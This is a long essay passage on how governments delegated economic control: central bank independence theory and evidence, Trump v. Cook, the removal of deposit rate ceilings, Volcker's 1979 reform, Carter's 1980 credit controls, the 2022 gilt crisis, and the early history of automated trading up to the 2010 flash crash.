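Chief Justice Roberts, in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), traces the idea of an independent central bank to the Revolutionary War. The Continental Congress had printed so much money that its currency was nearly worthless, and in 1781 it decided to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money in a separate bank. Economists later explained why even a well-intentioned government facing no such crisis might want to do the same.

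Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and set prices. Output is y, and yₙ is its normal level, which the economy reaches when inflation is what people expected. Surprise inflation makes labour cheaper for firms than workers had bargained for, so output rises above normal:

y = yₙ + a(π − πᵉ)

The government dislikes inflation, but it also wants output to be k above normal, perhaps because taxes and monopolies keep normal output too low. It tries to minimise the loss

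π² + λ(y − yₙ − k)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Once people have fixed their expectations, the government does best by choosing the π at which the slope of this loss is zero:

2π + 2λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

People understand the government's position, so on average they expect the inflation that it will choose. Putting πᵉ = π into the equation removes the surprise and leaves

π = λak

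With a = 1, k = 4 and λ = 0.5, inflation settles at 2 points, and output is no higher than normal. The table lists the alternatives and scores each one by the government's own loss function.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a believed promise of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Government breaks the promise | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
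| Nobody believes the promise | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Government delegates to a banker with λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 8.16 |

If people believed a government's promise of low inflation, the government would gain by breaking it, so people don't believe it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it into a theory of inflation in 1983. The last row of the table shows Kenneth Rogoff's proposal, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), to appoint a central banker who cares less about output than society does. At λ = 0.1, equilibrium inflation is only 0.4 points, so the government gets nearly all the benefit of a promise it could not have kept itself.

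A central banker who cared only about inflation would do too little in a recession. Suppose an unexpected shock would cut output by 3 points if inflation did not change. A policymaker who puts a weight of λ = 0.5 on output lets inflation rise by 1 point and output fall by 2, while a banker with λ = 0.1 lets inflation rise by only 0.27 points and output fall by 2.73. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who was tougher on inflation than society but still cared about output.

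Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) adds an override. The government can overrule the banker, but doing so brings a penalty, such as a public row, that is too severe to be worthwhile in ordinary times. When a shock is large enough to make overruling worthwhile, the banker concedes just enough to prevent it. The government therefore never uses the override, but having it changes policy in the emergencies for which it exists. Section 19 has never been used, which is consistent with this model but equally consistent with Chancellors having been content with the Bank's decisions or afraid of how investors would react.

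Two other objections are more basic. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Fed, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he and his colleagues had not been trying to push output above normal. If he is right, k is zero and so is the bias, and the high inflation of the 1970s needs another explanation, such as oil prices or bad forecasts. Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break its promise about inflation should be equally tempted to break its promise to leave the central bank alone. His objection has merit, but repealing a statute takes longer than cutting interest rates and attracts more attention. Delegation therefore makes the promise harder to break, though how much harder depends on the country.

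### Whether independence lowers inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks scored highest on indices of independence, had average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain scored lowest and averaged roughly 8%. Independence had no visible connection with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation seemed to have no drawback. Finance ministers found this persuasive, though a correlation across sixteen countries cannot establish that independence caused the lower inflation.

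Independence is also hard to measure, because the indices mostly score statutes. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of 72 countries on features such as the governor's term, who settles policy disputes and how much the bank may lend to the government. More legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries, but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was more informative, and frequent changes went with higher inflation. In Argentina, governors lasted about a year on average. The three suggested that if the governor changes more than once every four or five years, governors probably depend on the government, because they do not outlast an electoral term.

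Governor turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a governor who always obeys the government can keep the job for decades. High inflation could also cause turnover, rather than result from it, if governments dismiss governors because inflation is high.

Adam Posen objected that something else may explain both the law and the inflation rate. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argued that low inflation needs a political constituency willing to defend it, usually the financial sector. Countries where banks strongly oppose inflation will tend to pass laws protecting the central bank, and to have low inflation with or without those laws. When Posen added a measure of this opposition to his comparison, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. People often make the same argument about the German public, which remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. Posen's measure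 relied on rough signs such as how a country regulates its banks, so his finding weakens the earlier result but does not firmly establish another.

If the credibility theory is right, an independent central bank should also be able to reduce inflation with less unemployment, because people will believe the bank and lower their wage demands as soon as it announces its intention. Debelle and Fischer found no such advantage for the German central bank, and Posen's later comparisons showed none for independent banks in general. This counts against the credibility theory, but independent central banks may still have kept inflation low simply because they were willing to raise rates and accept the unemployment.

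Reforms with a known date give somewhat different evidence. In the weeks after Brown's announcement, the inflation rate implied by British government bond prices fell by about half a percentage point. Evidently, investors thought the transfer mattered even before the new committee had done anything. In New Zealand, however, inflation fell by more than half between 1987 and the passage of the Act. A government determined to end inflation passed the law, which is roughly what Posen's argument implies.

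### Turkey's governors

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, after a financial crisis. The statute made price stability the bank's main goal, let the bank choose its own instruments and protected the governor from dismissal except on narrow grounds. Inflation fell from above 50% to single digits within a few years. In 2018, when the country moved to a presidential system, decrees gave the President the power to appoint the governor and weakened the protection of the governor's term. The statute kept the price stability goal and the promise of autonomy.

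Turkey's President Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Governor Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 and complained that the governor had not cut rates when told to. He dismissed the next governor in November 2020. That governor's successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the main rate to 19% in March 2021, and Erdoğan dismissed him two days later. Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14% by the end of that year, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised the rate to 50% by March 2024.

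An index that scored only the bank's stated goal and its authority over interest rates would have missed most of this. Governor turnover would have revealed it, at about one change a year between mid-2019 and early 2024. The dates also differ by the kind of control. Formal protection weakened in 2018, the first dismissal came in 2019, and the largest departure from orthodox policy came in 2021. Erdoğan took the power back easily, and Turkish households bore most of the cost.

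### Wider powers after 2008

The transfers of the 1990s gave central banks control of a short-term interest rate. When the financial crisis pushed such rates close to zero, central banks began creating money to buy bonds and bring down long-term rates too. The Fed's assets grew from about $0.9 trillion in mid-2008 to nearly $9 trillion in 2022, and the Bank of England's purchases reached £895 billion. Central banks also gained powers to supervise banks. Brown had moved banking supervision out of the Bank of England in 1997, and Parliament moved it back in 2013. The European Central Bank began supervising the largest eurozone banks in 2014.

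Bond purchases made central banking harder to separate from public finance. The Bank of England pays its main interest rate on the money it created to buy the bonds, so at the peak of its holdings a one-point rise in that rate cost the public sector about £9 billion a year. The Treasury had agreed in 2009 to cover any losses. It received about £124 billion from the Bank while rates were low, then began paying the Bank in 2022. A committee appointed to control inflation had gained a large effect on the government's budget without anyone having proposed it.

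This transfer was less visible, though it happened in public. Chancellors approved each increase in the limit on the Bank of England's purchases, and Parliament debated the laws on supervision. Some steps limited central banks' powers, as in 2010, when Congress required the Treasury Secretary's approval for the Fed's emergency lending programmes. But no one ever decided whether unelected officials should hold all of these powers together. In 2023 the House of Lords economic affairs committee concluded that the Bank of England's accountability had not kept pace with its growing remit, and recommended that Parliament review the Bank's work every five years.

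German judges tried to enforce a limit in May 2020, when the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank had not shown that its purchases of government bonds were proportionate to their economic side effects. The German central bank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the purchases were shown to be proportionate. The European Central Bank released documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The ruling made officials justify the purchases but did not return any decisions to politicians.

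Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed a more general line in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would let legislators delegate a power to an agency insulated from daily politics only if the case passes several tests:

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to monitor whether the agency meets it.
- Society's preferences about that goal are reasonably stable.
- Politicians would have trouble keeping their own commitments to it.
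- The agency has instruments that people can reasonably expect to work.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values.

Tucker adds conditions for agencies with several jobs. The jobs should be closely connected, each should pass the tests separately, and a different committee should be responsible for each. Legislators should also decide in advance who may extend the agency's powers in an emergency.

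Setting a short-term rate to meet an inflation target passes these tests fairly easily, while choosing which industries should get cheap loans fails the last one. Large purchases of government bonds are a borderline case. They raise the prices of assets that richer people disproportionately own, but they may also save the jobs of people who own none. Every rate change redistributes money between borrowers and savers, so Tucker's last test depends on what counts as "big", and each new programme can be only a little bigger than the one before. His demand for advance rules about emergencies is more useful, because officials can check whether such rules exist without settling that question. Section 19 partly satisfies this demand, since it sets out how ministers can take back monetary policy, but it doesn't set out how far the Bank may extend its methods before asking them.

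### Trump v. Cook

The law gives the Federal Reserve's seven governors 14-year terms and lets the President remove them only "for cause". No President had tried to remove one until August 2025. That month a housing official accused Lisa Cook, whom President Biden had appointed, of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the Fed. President Trump demanded her resignation within half an hour after the accusation appeared online and announced her dismissal five days later. Cook denied the allegation and sued. According to *Supreme Court rules against Donald Trump* (Sherman, 2026), replacing her could give Trump's appointees a majority of the board. That would not by itself give them control of interest rates, which the governors set together with five presidents of the Fed's regional banks.

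On 29 June 2026, the same day it let Trump fire members of the FTC, the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let him remove Cook while her case continued. Roberts wrote for the majority that a President must tell a governor the charges and give her a chance to answer before dismissing her, which Trump had not done. Under the ruling, courts may review whether there was cause and may keep a governor in office during that review. The majority also held that protecting governors from removal is constitutional, although the government had not disputed it. Justice Kavanaugh explained that even temporary doubt on the point could cause turmoil in the world economy.

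The majority did not define "cause". The government had argued that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough, while Cook had argued that only a short list of failings, mostly in office, would qualify. Roberts found the first reading too lenient and the second too strict. He asked for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, and he accepted that close calls were inevitable. The Court also did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong. The ruling therefore gives governors a procedure they can insist on, but only a rough idea of what they can be removed for.

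The constitutional argument for the Fed's independence has a weak point. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, most of whose directors the President did not control. Justice Thomas replied in dissent that those banks had no executive power, whereas the Fed, like the FTC, writes binding rules and punishes people who break them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) records that Justice Barrett, who also dissented, saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling. Justice Kagan, who supported independence for agencies like the FTC, had made a similar point a year earlier. Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire* (2025) quotes her view that the Fed's independence rests on the "same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of other agencies.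 Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both June cases.

History supports independence for monetary policy much more strongly than for bank regulation, and Roberts seems to have recognized this. He accepted the Fed's existing powers, but added in a footnote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". This draws a line against widening the Fed's mandate, and like Tucker's line, it depends on a judgment of degree. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists as still open the question of how much executive power a protected Fed may exercise.

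On the day of the ruling, Trump promised to try again, which another footnote expressly allowed. ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that by August the White House was demanding a response from Cook. A presidential memorandum of 7 October ordered a closed hearing of no more than four hours, according to *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026). The White House called the panel a "committee of inquiry". President Taft had once convened a body of that name, which Roberts had mentioned as more than the law required. The new panel's three members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose for their posts.

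The hearing was originally scheduled for 6 November. That day both sides asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit, as Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported, and the White House moved the hearing to 14 December. Cook's lawyer then refused to let her attend. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), he called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her.

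Cook remained in office in mid-November 2026, and formal control over interest rates had not moved. Effective control is harder to judge, because a President can influence a governor's vote without winning a dismissal case. Roberts acknowledged this when he wrote that a governor who could lose her job over any past misstep would weigh that in deciding how to vote. If Trump dismisses Cook again, judges will have to decide what "cause" means, and until they do, the other governors cannot be sure what they could be dismissed for.

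## Interest rates and credit left to markets

From 1933 the Federal Reserve, which still controls a short-term interest rate, also capped the interest that banks could pay depositors, and from 1966 Congress used such caps to steer money towards housing. Between 1970 and 1986, regulators and legislators gave up these powers to the market rather than to an agency or committee. Savers, banks and borrowers then settled the rates among themselves, so there was no official, like an FTC commissioner, whom a President could dismiss.

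### How a limit on savings rates rationed mortgages

The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. It also required the Fed to cap the rates that banks paid on savings accounts and fixed-term deposits, which it did through Regulation Q. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) traces the law to a belief that banks in the 1920s had competed too hard for deposits and then bought risky assets to cover the interest. The ceilings hardly mattered for thirty years. In 1936, for example, banks could pay up to 2.5% on savings, while Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, generally yielded less than 0.25%.

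By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5%. The Fed had raised the ceiling on bank deposit rates late in 1965, and large banks moved to the new maximum at once, which surprised Fed officials. The banks drew deposits away from savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which lent mainly for mortgages, and housing credit shrank. In September 1966 Congress extended the ceilings, originally a rule about bank safety, to S&Ls and savings banks. It used them to influence who got credit, letting these institutions pay slightly more than commercial banks so that savers would prefer the lenders that financed homes.

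This worked only while market rates stayed near the ceilings. When market rates rose well above them, savers withdrew their money and bought Treasury bills, S&Ls had less to lend, and builders put up fewer houses. *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters* (Koch, 2015) found, using records of individual banks from 1959 onwards, that banks' lending growth fell sharply when the ceilings were binding. In 1970 the Treasury made it harder for small savers to leave by raising the smallest bill it sold from $1,000 to $10,000. Homebuyers and builders therefore bore much of the burden of each fight against inflation, and people with modest savings earned less than the market rate.

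### Who removed the ceilings

| Date | Step | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1970 | No ceiling on short-term certificates of deposit of $100,000 or more | The Fed | The railway company Penn Central had gone bankrupt, and firms shut out of other markets needed bank loans |
| From 1971 | Money market funds, which pool savers' money and pay market rates | Private firms | Profit from savers who wanted to escape the ceilings |
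| May 1973 | No ceiling on any certificate of $100,000 or more | The Fed | Banks were struggling to keep large depositors |
| June 1978 | Six-month certificates of at least $10,000, with a ceiling tied to the Treasury bill rate | The Fed and other bank regulators | Deposits were leaving S&Ls |
| March 1980 | Phase-out of ceilings over six years | Congress and President Carter | The ceilings were unfair to small savers |
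| 1982 | A new account that could pay market rates immediately | Congress and President Reagan | Banks and S&Ls were losing deposits to money market funds |
| March 1986 | End of the remaining ceilings on savings and fixed-term deposits | Nobody new, since the 1980 Act had set the deadline | |

The ban on interest on demand deposits lasted until 2011, by which time it affected only businesses.

The exemptions for large depositors created much of the pressure for the 1980 Act. In 1979 a bank could pay at most 5.25% on an ordinary savings account, while consumer prices rose by about 13%. Someone with $5,000 in such an account lost roughly 7% of their savings' purchasing power that year and had too little to buy a six-month certificate. Large banks wanted to remove the ceilings, while S&Ls, estate agents, builders and unions generally wanted to keep them. According to Federal Reserve History,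 consumer groups and organisations for retired people broke the deadlock by joining the campaign for repeal because of how small savers were treated.

In 1972, a commission appointed by President Nixon recommended that Congress lift the ceilings gradually but leave the Fed a standby power to restore them if S&Ls could not raise funds. Congress kept no such power after 1986. By then it would have been of little use, because money market funds had grown from less than $5 billion at the end of 1977 to about $75 billion three years later. To restore the ceilings without losing deposits again, regulators would have had to cap the funds' returns as well.

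Formal control over savings rates ended in 1986, but effective control was lost earlier, arguably between 1973 and 1979. In 1971 the Fed could still have restored the ceiling on large certificates of deposit fairly easily. By 1979 officials were tying one ceiling to the market rate, and savers were moving deposits out of accounts under the others. People could see much of this happening, since they argued about the ceilings throughout the decade.

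### Krippner's explanation

The sociologist Greta Krippner, in *Capitalizing on Crisis* (2011), offers an explanation for the whole sequence. Growth slowed in the late 1960s, and there was no longer enough cheap credit for everyone who had come to expect it. Officials who controlled credit had to choose between homebuyers, city governments and large companies, and each choice made enemies. Leaving the choice to markets let them avoid blame. In her account, they were trying to escape one immediate difficulty after another, and nobody planned the much larger financial sector that resulted. Stoller (2014), in *Greta Krippner's "Capitalizing on Crisis" Describes Real Origins of Financial Deregulation*, stresses that, by her dates, much of the new system was in place by 1980, before Reagan took office.

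Krippner also writes that officials expected higher interest rates to discourage borrowing once the ceilings were gone, but people kept borrowing at rates that had once seemed prohibitive. The ceilings had cut off mortgage lending abruptly, so without them the Fed had to raise rates further to get the same restraint. Koch provides some support for this, finding that monetary policy affected banks' lending more when the ceilings were binding.

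The record supports Krippner's claim that nobody planned the whole process. The decision-makers changed from one step to the next, and most of their reasons concerned an emergency or a particular group of depositors. The 1980 Act is harder to describe as a way to avoid choosing who would gain and who would lose, because Congress openly took the savers' side against the S&Ls after the Senate held 1979 hearings titled "Equity for the Small Saver". But after making that choice once, legislators no longer had to defend a particular savings rate each time market rates moved, which is closer to what Krippner describes.

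### The Fed's new method of October 1979

Krippner's argument also covers monetary policy, where it can be checked against transcripts. Until October 1979 the Fed's policy committee set a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Under Paul Volcker, who had become chairman in August, it switched to targeting growth in the money supply. The committee chose a growth rate, and its staff worked out the bank reserves consistent with it. The Fed then aimed to supply a set amount of reserves, not counting those that banks borrowed from it directly. If money grew too fast, banks needed more reserves than the Fed was supplying and bid up the funds rate. The committee let the rate move within a range of four percentage points, up from half a point. The rate rose from about 11.5% in September 1979 to more than 19% by April 1980.

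*The Reform of October 1979* (Lindsey, Orphanides and Rasche, 2005) gives twelve reasons for the change, most of them about inflation. Raising rates in small steps had failed to control it. On 18 September the Fed's governors had split four to three over a half-point rise in the rate at which the Fed lends to banks, and traders took the vote as a sign that the Fed would soon stop tightening. Gold and copper prices then jumped. Volcker wanted a visible break with the old approach and wanted the public to believe that the Fed would restrain the money supply.

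The reasons covered so far concern economic policy and leave little for Krippner to explain, but two of the twelve concern distance from responsibility. Nancy Teeters and Emmett Rice were both governors who had opposed the September rise. Teeters said later that the new method "did let us step back a bit", and Rice doubted that anyone on the committee would have voted for a rate of 20%. Volcker wrote in 1992 that he would not have had support for deliberately raising rates that far. These are recollections, but in a transcript from January 1980 Volcker tells the committee that when the funds rate moved unexpectedly, "we at least avoid making a concrete decision". Lindsey and colleagues, who had all worked for the Federal Reserve, conclude that members probably did want to obscure their responsibility for output and jobs.

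The two explanations are closely connected. Fed staff found that targeting the funds rate could in principle control money just as well as targeting reserves, but they preferred reserves because a committee that had to name the interest rate would be unlikely to name one high enough. So the new method controlled the money supply better partly because nobody had to vote for the resulting rate.

That supports Krippner's account of how the method worked, but less clearly her account of the motive. Volcker said he had wanted to "discipline ourselves", which sounds more like a government limiting its own choices than one avoiding blame. He also accepted more responsibility for inflation than Arthur Burns had. A week before the change, Burns had argued in a lecture that central banks could do little about inflation while politicians and the public demanded high employment. Under Volcker, the Fed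 took responsibility for controlling inflation but distanced itself somewhat from the interest rates it used to do so.

The committee kept control of interest rates under the new method. It still chose the money targets and the permitted range for the funds rate, and Volcker had told members in October that he regarded the change as temporary. When he asked in January whether to continue, one member called going back "unthinkable", but the committee moved away from the method in the autumn of 1982. Anyone relying on what the committee said after three months would have wrongly concluded that the change was already irreversible.

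### The credit controls of 1980

In March 1980 President Carter tried to take back some control over who borrowed. He used a December 1969 amendment that let the President authorise the Fed to control "any or all extensions of credit". Two members of Congress had attached it to a bill renewing the regulators' authority over deposit ceilings. Schreft, in *Credit Controls* (1990), recounts that this authority was about to expire, so Congress passed the amendment without formal hearings. Nixon thought the amendment undesirable but signed the bill because he wanted the ceilings.

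Carter had rejected credit controls in 1978 as inefficient and unfair. By early 1980 inflation was much higher and he was facing a challenge for his party's nomination. From internal memos, Schreft concludes that his advisers supported controls on consumer credit for political reasons. On 14 March he invoked the 1969 Act, and the Fed announced its programme:

- Banks and finance companies should keep loan growth for the year between 6% and 9%. This was nominally voluntary, but large lenders had to report every month.
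- Lenders had to deposit 15% of any increase in certain consumer credit, including credit cards, with the Fed and earn no interest on it. Mortgages and car loans were exempt.
- Money market funds had to deposit 15% of any growth in their assets on the same terms.
- Large banks faced higher reserve requirements and a surcharge on frequent borrowing from the Fed, and some of the reserve rules now applied to banks outside the Federal Reserve System.

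The deposit rule made new card lending more expensive without banning it. A lender had to raise about $115 to lend $100 and deposit $15 with the Fed. At a funding cost of 16%, this raised the annual cost of the loan from $16 to $18.40, or by 2.4 percentage points. The rule covered about $184 billion of credit, less than 5% of all credit in the economy, and economists quoted in the press dismissed it as symbolic. Volcker had expected it to do little at first. In an interview quoted in Kling's *forgotten macroeconomic history*, he explained that card borrowing peaks around Christmas, so lenders would not reach the threshold for months.

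Consumers cut back on borrowing anyway. Retail sales fell at the fastest rate in 29 years, and applications for charge accounts at major retailers dropped by about 20%. In an April poll, 58% of Americans said they were using credit cards less than the year before. Some cut up their cards and mailed the pieces to the White House. National output fell at an annual rate of about 8% in the second quarter. The Fed relaxed the controls in May and announced in early July that it would end them.

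Economists still dispute how much of the recession the controls caused. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose dates economists generally use, puts the start of the recession in January, two months before Carter's announcement. Home sales were already falling in February, and the funds rate was above 16% on the day he spoke. Schreft claims only that the controls might have made the recession worse, largely by making consumers less willing to buy. As borrowing collapsed, the money supply fell below the Fed's targets, and under the October method this pushed the funds rate down to about 9% by July. The timing of the recovery doesn't settle the dispute, because credit became cheaper at the same time as the controls ended. The evidence is consistent with the controls having deepened a recession already under way, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

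Carter's legal authority was never seriously disputed, except in a complaint about the rule for money market funds. His officials could change how much people borrowed, but they could not predict by how much. If control means reliably reaching the goals one sets, as Chin and colleagues define it, their large effect on borrowing did not amount to control. No President had used this power before, and officials had to issue nine press releases in eight weeks to explain the rules. The 1969 Act expired in 1982, and Congress did not revive it.

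Seventeen days after imposing the credit controls, Carter signed the Act that phased out the ceilings on deposit rates. His administration was taking back power over the amount of credit while giving up power over the interest paid on savings, which is hard to reconcile with any overall plan.

### Britain in the autumn of 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27. He proposed to borrow the money and published no independent forecast. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar three days later. The yield on 30-year British government bonds rose from below 4% to about 5% by 28 September. Many people concluded that investors had overruled an elected government.

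Pension funds had made the gilt market more fragile than the government realised. They must pay pensions decades from now, and when long-term interest rates fall, they need more money today to cover them. Many had guarded against this by borrowing against their gilts to buy more gilts, an approach called liability-driven investment (LDI). A fund with £100 million of its own might borrow another £100 million to hold £200 million of gilts. If gilt prices fall by a quarter, its gilts are worth £150 million and its own share is £50 million. To make its debt equal to its own share again, it must sell £50 million of gilts and repay half the loan. When many funds do this in the same week, prices fall further and they have to sell again.

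No government had chosen this arrangement. From the early 2000s, new accounting rules required companies to report pension deficits at market values, which encouraged their pension funds to hold more gilts. Years of low interest rates then encouraged the funds to borrow. Each step made sense for an individual fund, but together these steps left the government dependent on investors who would have to sell if yields rose quickly.

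On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank later doubled the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts, but it bought only £19.3 billion and had sold all of these holdings by January. Kwarteng dropped his cut to the top rate of income tax on 3 October. On 14 October the Prime Minister, Liz Truss, dismissed him and abandoned his plan to cancel a rise in corporation tax. His successor reversed most of the remaining tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

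Research from the Bank suggests that forced selling caused much of the damage. Gabor Pinter's *An Anatomy of the 2022 Gilt Market Crisis* (2023) showed that the institutions that had borrowed most against their gilts sold most heavily. *Fire Sales of Safe Assets* (2024), by Pinter, Emil Siriwardane and Danny Walker, estimated that forced sales accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices. Truss has used findings of this kind to blame the Bank and the pension regulators. The Bank has an interest in how the crisis is explained because it was responsible for financial stability, but this estimate hardly flatters it, since it attributes so much of the fall to a weakness in the financial system.

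The tax plan started the rise in yields, which was already costly before the pension funds' borrowing turned it into an emergency. Gilts fell on 23 September, before the worst of the forced sales, and the funds' debts don't explain the fall in the pound. Without the forced sales, the government would probably still have faced higher borrowing costs, but it would have had more time to decide whether its tax cuts were worth them.

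The Bank's deadline shortened that time too. On 11 October its Governor, Andrew Bailey, told pension funds that they had three days left to sort out their finances, and Truss dismissed Kwarteng on the last of those days. The Bank had a good reason to set a deadline, because inflation was near 10% and open-ended purchases would have looked like printing money to pay for tax cuts. But unelected officials were still deciding how long an elected government would have their help in the market.

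It is also doubtful that the government had much control to lose. In 1976, when Britain still restricted the movement of money abroad, a fall in the pound led the government to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and cut its spending plans. Truss's government kept the legal power to set taxes throughout, and it could have gone ahead with its plans if it had been willing to pay more to borrow. The 2022 crisis was new in its speed, which regulators could address. In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. In September 2025 the 30-year yield passed 5.7%, higher than at any time in 2022, but it had climbed over many months. No wave of forced selling followed, and the government did not have to abandon its budget.

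## Automated trading

When governments left interest rates to markets, they left them to people, mainly savers, bankers and dealers. In share and futures markets, people like these have since handed most of their decisions to software. The traders, brokers and exchange officials who gave up control answer to clients and regulators rather than voters. Their systems kept unusually precise records, so investigators can often establish what a program did, to the second, and who could have stopped it.

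### How people left the trading floor

Before 1976, a broker or clerk carried each order across the floor of the New York Stock Exchange to a specialist, the dealer responsible for trading in that share. That year the exchange introduced Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), which sent small orders to the specialist electronically. The investor still chose what to buy, and the specialist still set the price and could ask an exchange official to halt trading.

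In the 1980s firms used DOT for program trading, buying or selling a large basket of shares at once. A strategy called portfolio insurance went further by moving the decision about when to sell from a fund's managers to a formula. The managers chose a minimum value for the fund, and the formula set how much to hold in shares. Suppose a fund worth $100 million must not fall below $80 million, and a simple formula keeps three times the difference, or $60 million, in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million and the formula allows only $42 million in shares. The managers still hold $54 million, so they must sell $12 million. When many funds sell together, their sales push prices down further and the formulas require more sales.

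On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Nicholas Brady's presidential task force reported in January 1988 that portfolio insurers, who used formulas to decide how much to sell as prices fell, had begun that day far behind on their sales. Prices had fallen by about 10% over the previous three trading days. The formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders expected the remaining sales and tried to sell first. Richard Roll objected, in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), that prices collapsed in nearly every country he studied, including many with little program trading. Portfolio insurance probably explains the speed of the American fall better than it explains why prices began to fall.

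People could still interrupt the process. Fund managers decided how closely to follow the formula, although some fell behind because they could not sell fast enough. On 20 October the New York Stock Exchange restricted program trading through DOT, and Chicago's futures exchange suspended trading in index futures for part of the day. But the crash also led regulators to remove a human decision. Nasdaq had no trading floor, so its dealers did much of their business by telephone, and many stopped answering during the crash. From 1988 dealers had to let a computer system fill small orders at the prices they displayed.

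Electronic markets then took over the specialist's job. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, has traded electronically since 1997. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the exchange's matching engine fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. Nobody at the exchange chooses a price, and no dealer has a duty to keep buying when everyone else is selling. Traders still chose their own prices and quantities until firms wrote programs to do it.

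The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, hastened the change with Regulation NMS in 2005. One of its rules generally stopped a market from filling an order at a worse price than another market was displaying. The rule protected only prices available immediately and automatically, so traders could bypass any market where a person had to respond. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange handled about 79% of trading in its own listed shares in January 2005 and took 10.1 seconds on average to fill a small order. By October 2009, its share had fallen to 25% and the average time to 0.7 seconds. Nobody can consider an order in 0.7 seconds, so specialists must have lost effective control over most individual trades between those dates.

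By then, high-frequency traders accounted for much of the volume. These firms use software to trade very often with their own money and usually end the day holding little. The SEC wrote in its 2010 release that estimates of their share of American volume were typically 50% or higher, though the term had no clear definition. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, described an SEC count based on 17 firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority, in *High-Frequency Trading Activity in EU Equity Markets* (2014), applied two definitions to the same trades and got very different estimates.

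| Market and date | High-frequency share | Who counted as high-frequency |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 3–5 May 2010 | About a third of contracts | Accounts that traded very heavily but kept returning to small positions |
| American shares, 6 May 2010 | 40–50% of dollar volume | A group of 17 firms |
| European shares, May 2013 | 24% of value | Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading |
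| European shares, May 2013 | 43% of value | Firms whose fastest changes and cancellations of orders took less than a tenth of a second |

A European rule set to take effect once high-frequency firms passed 40% of trading would have applied under one of these definitions but not the other.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow was already down about 2.5%, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses on shares it owned. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the seller used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

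Gensler (2010), then the CFTC's chairman, told senators that month that an investor using such software picks settings from a menu and clicks "OK", and the algorithm then trades without further human intervention. The main human decision on 6 May was therefore the choice of settings. The same firm had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, but that time it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

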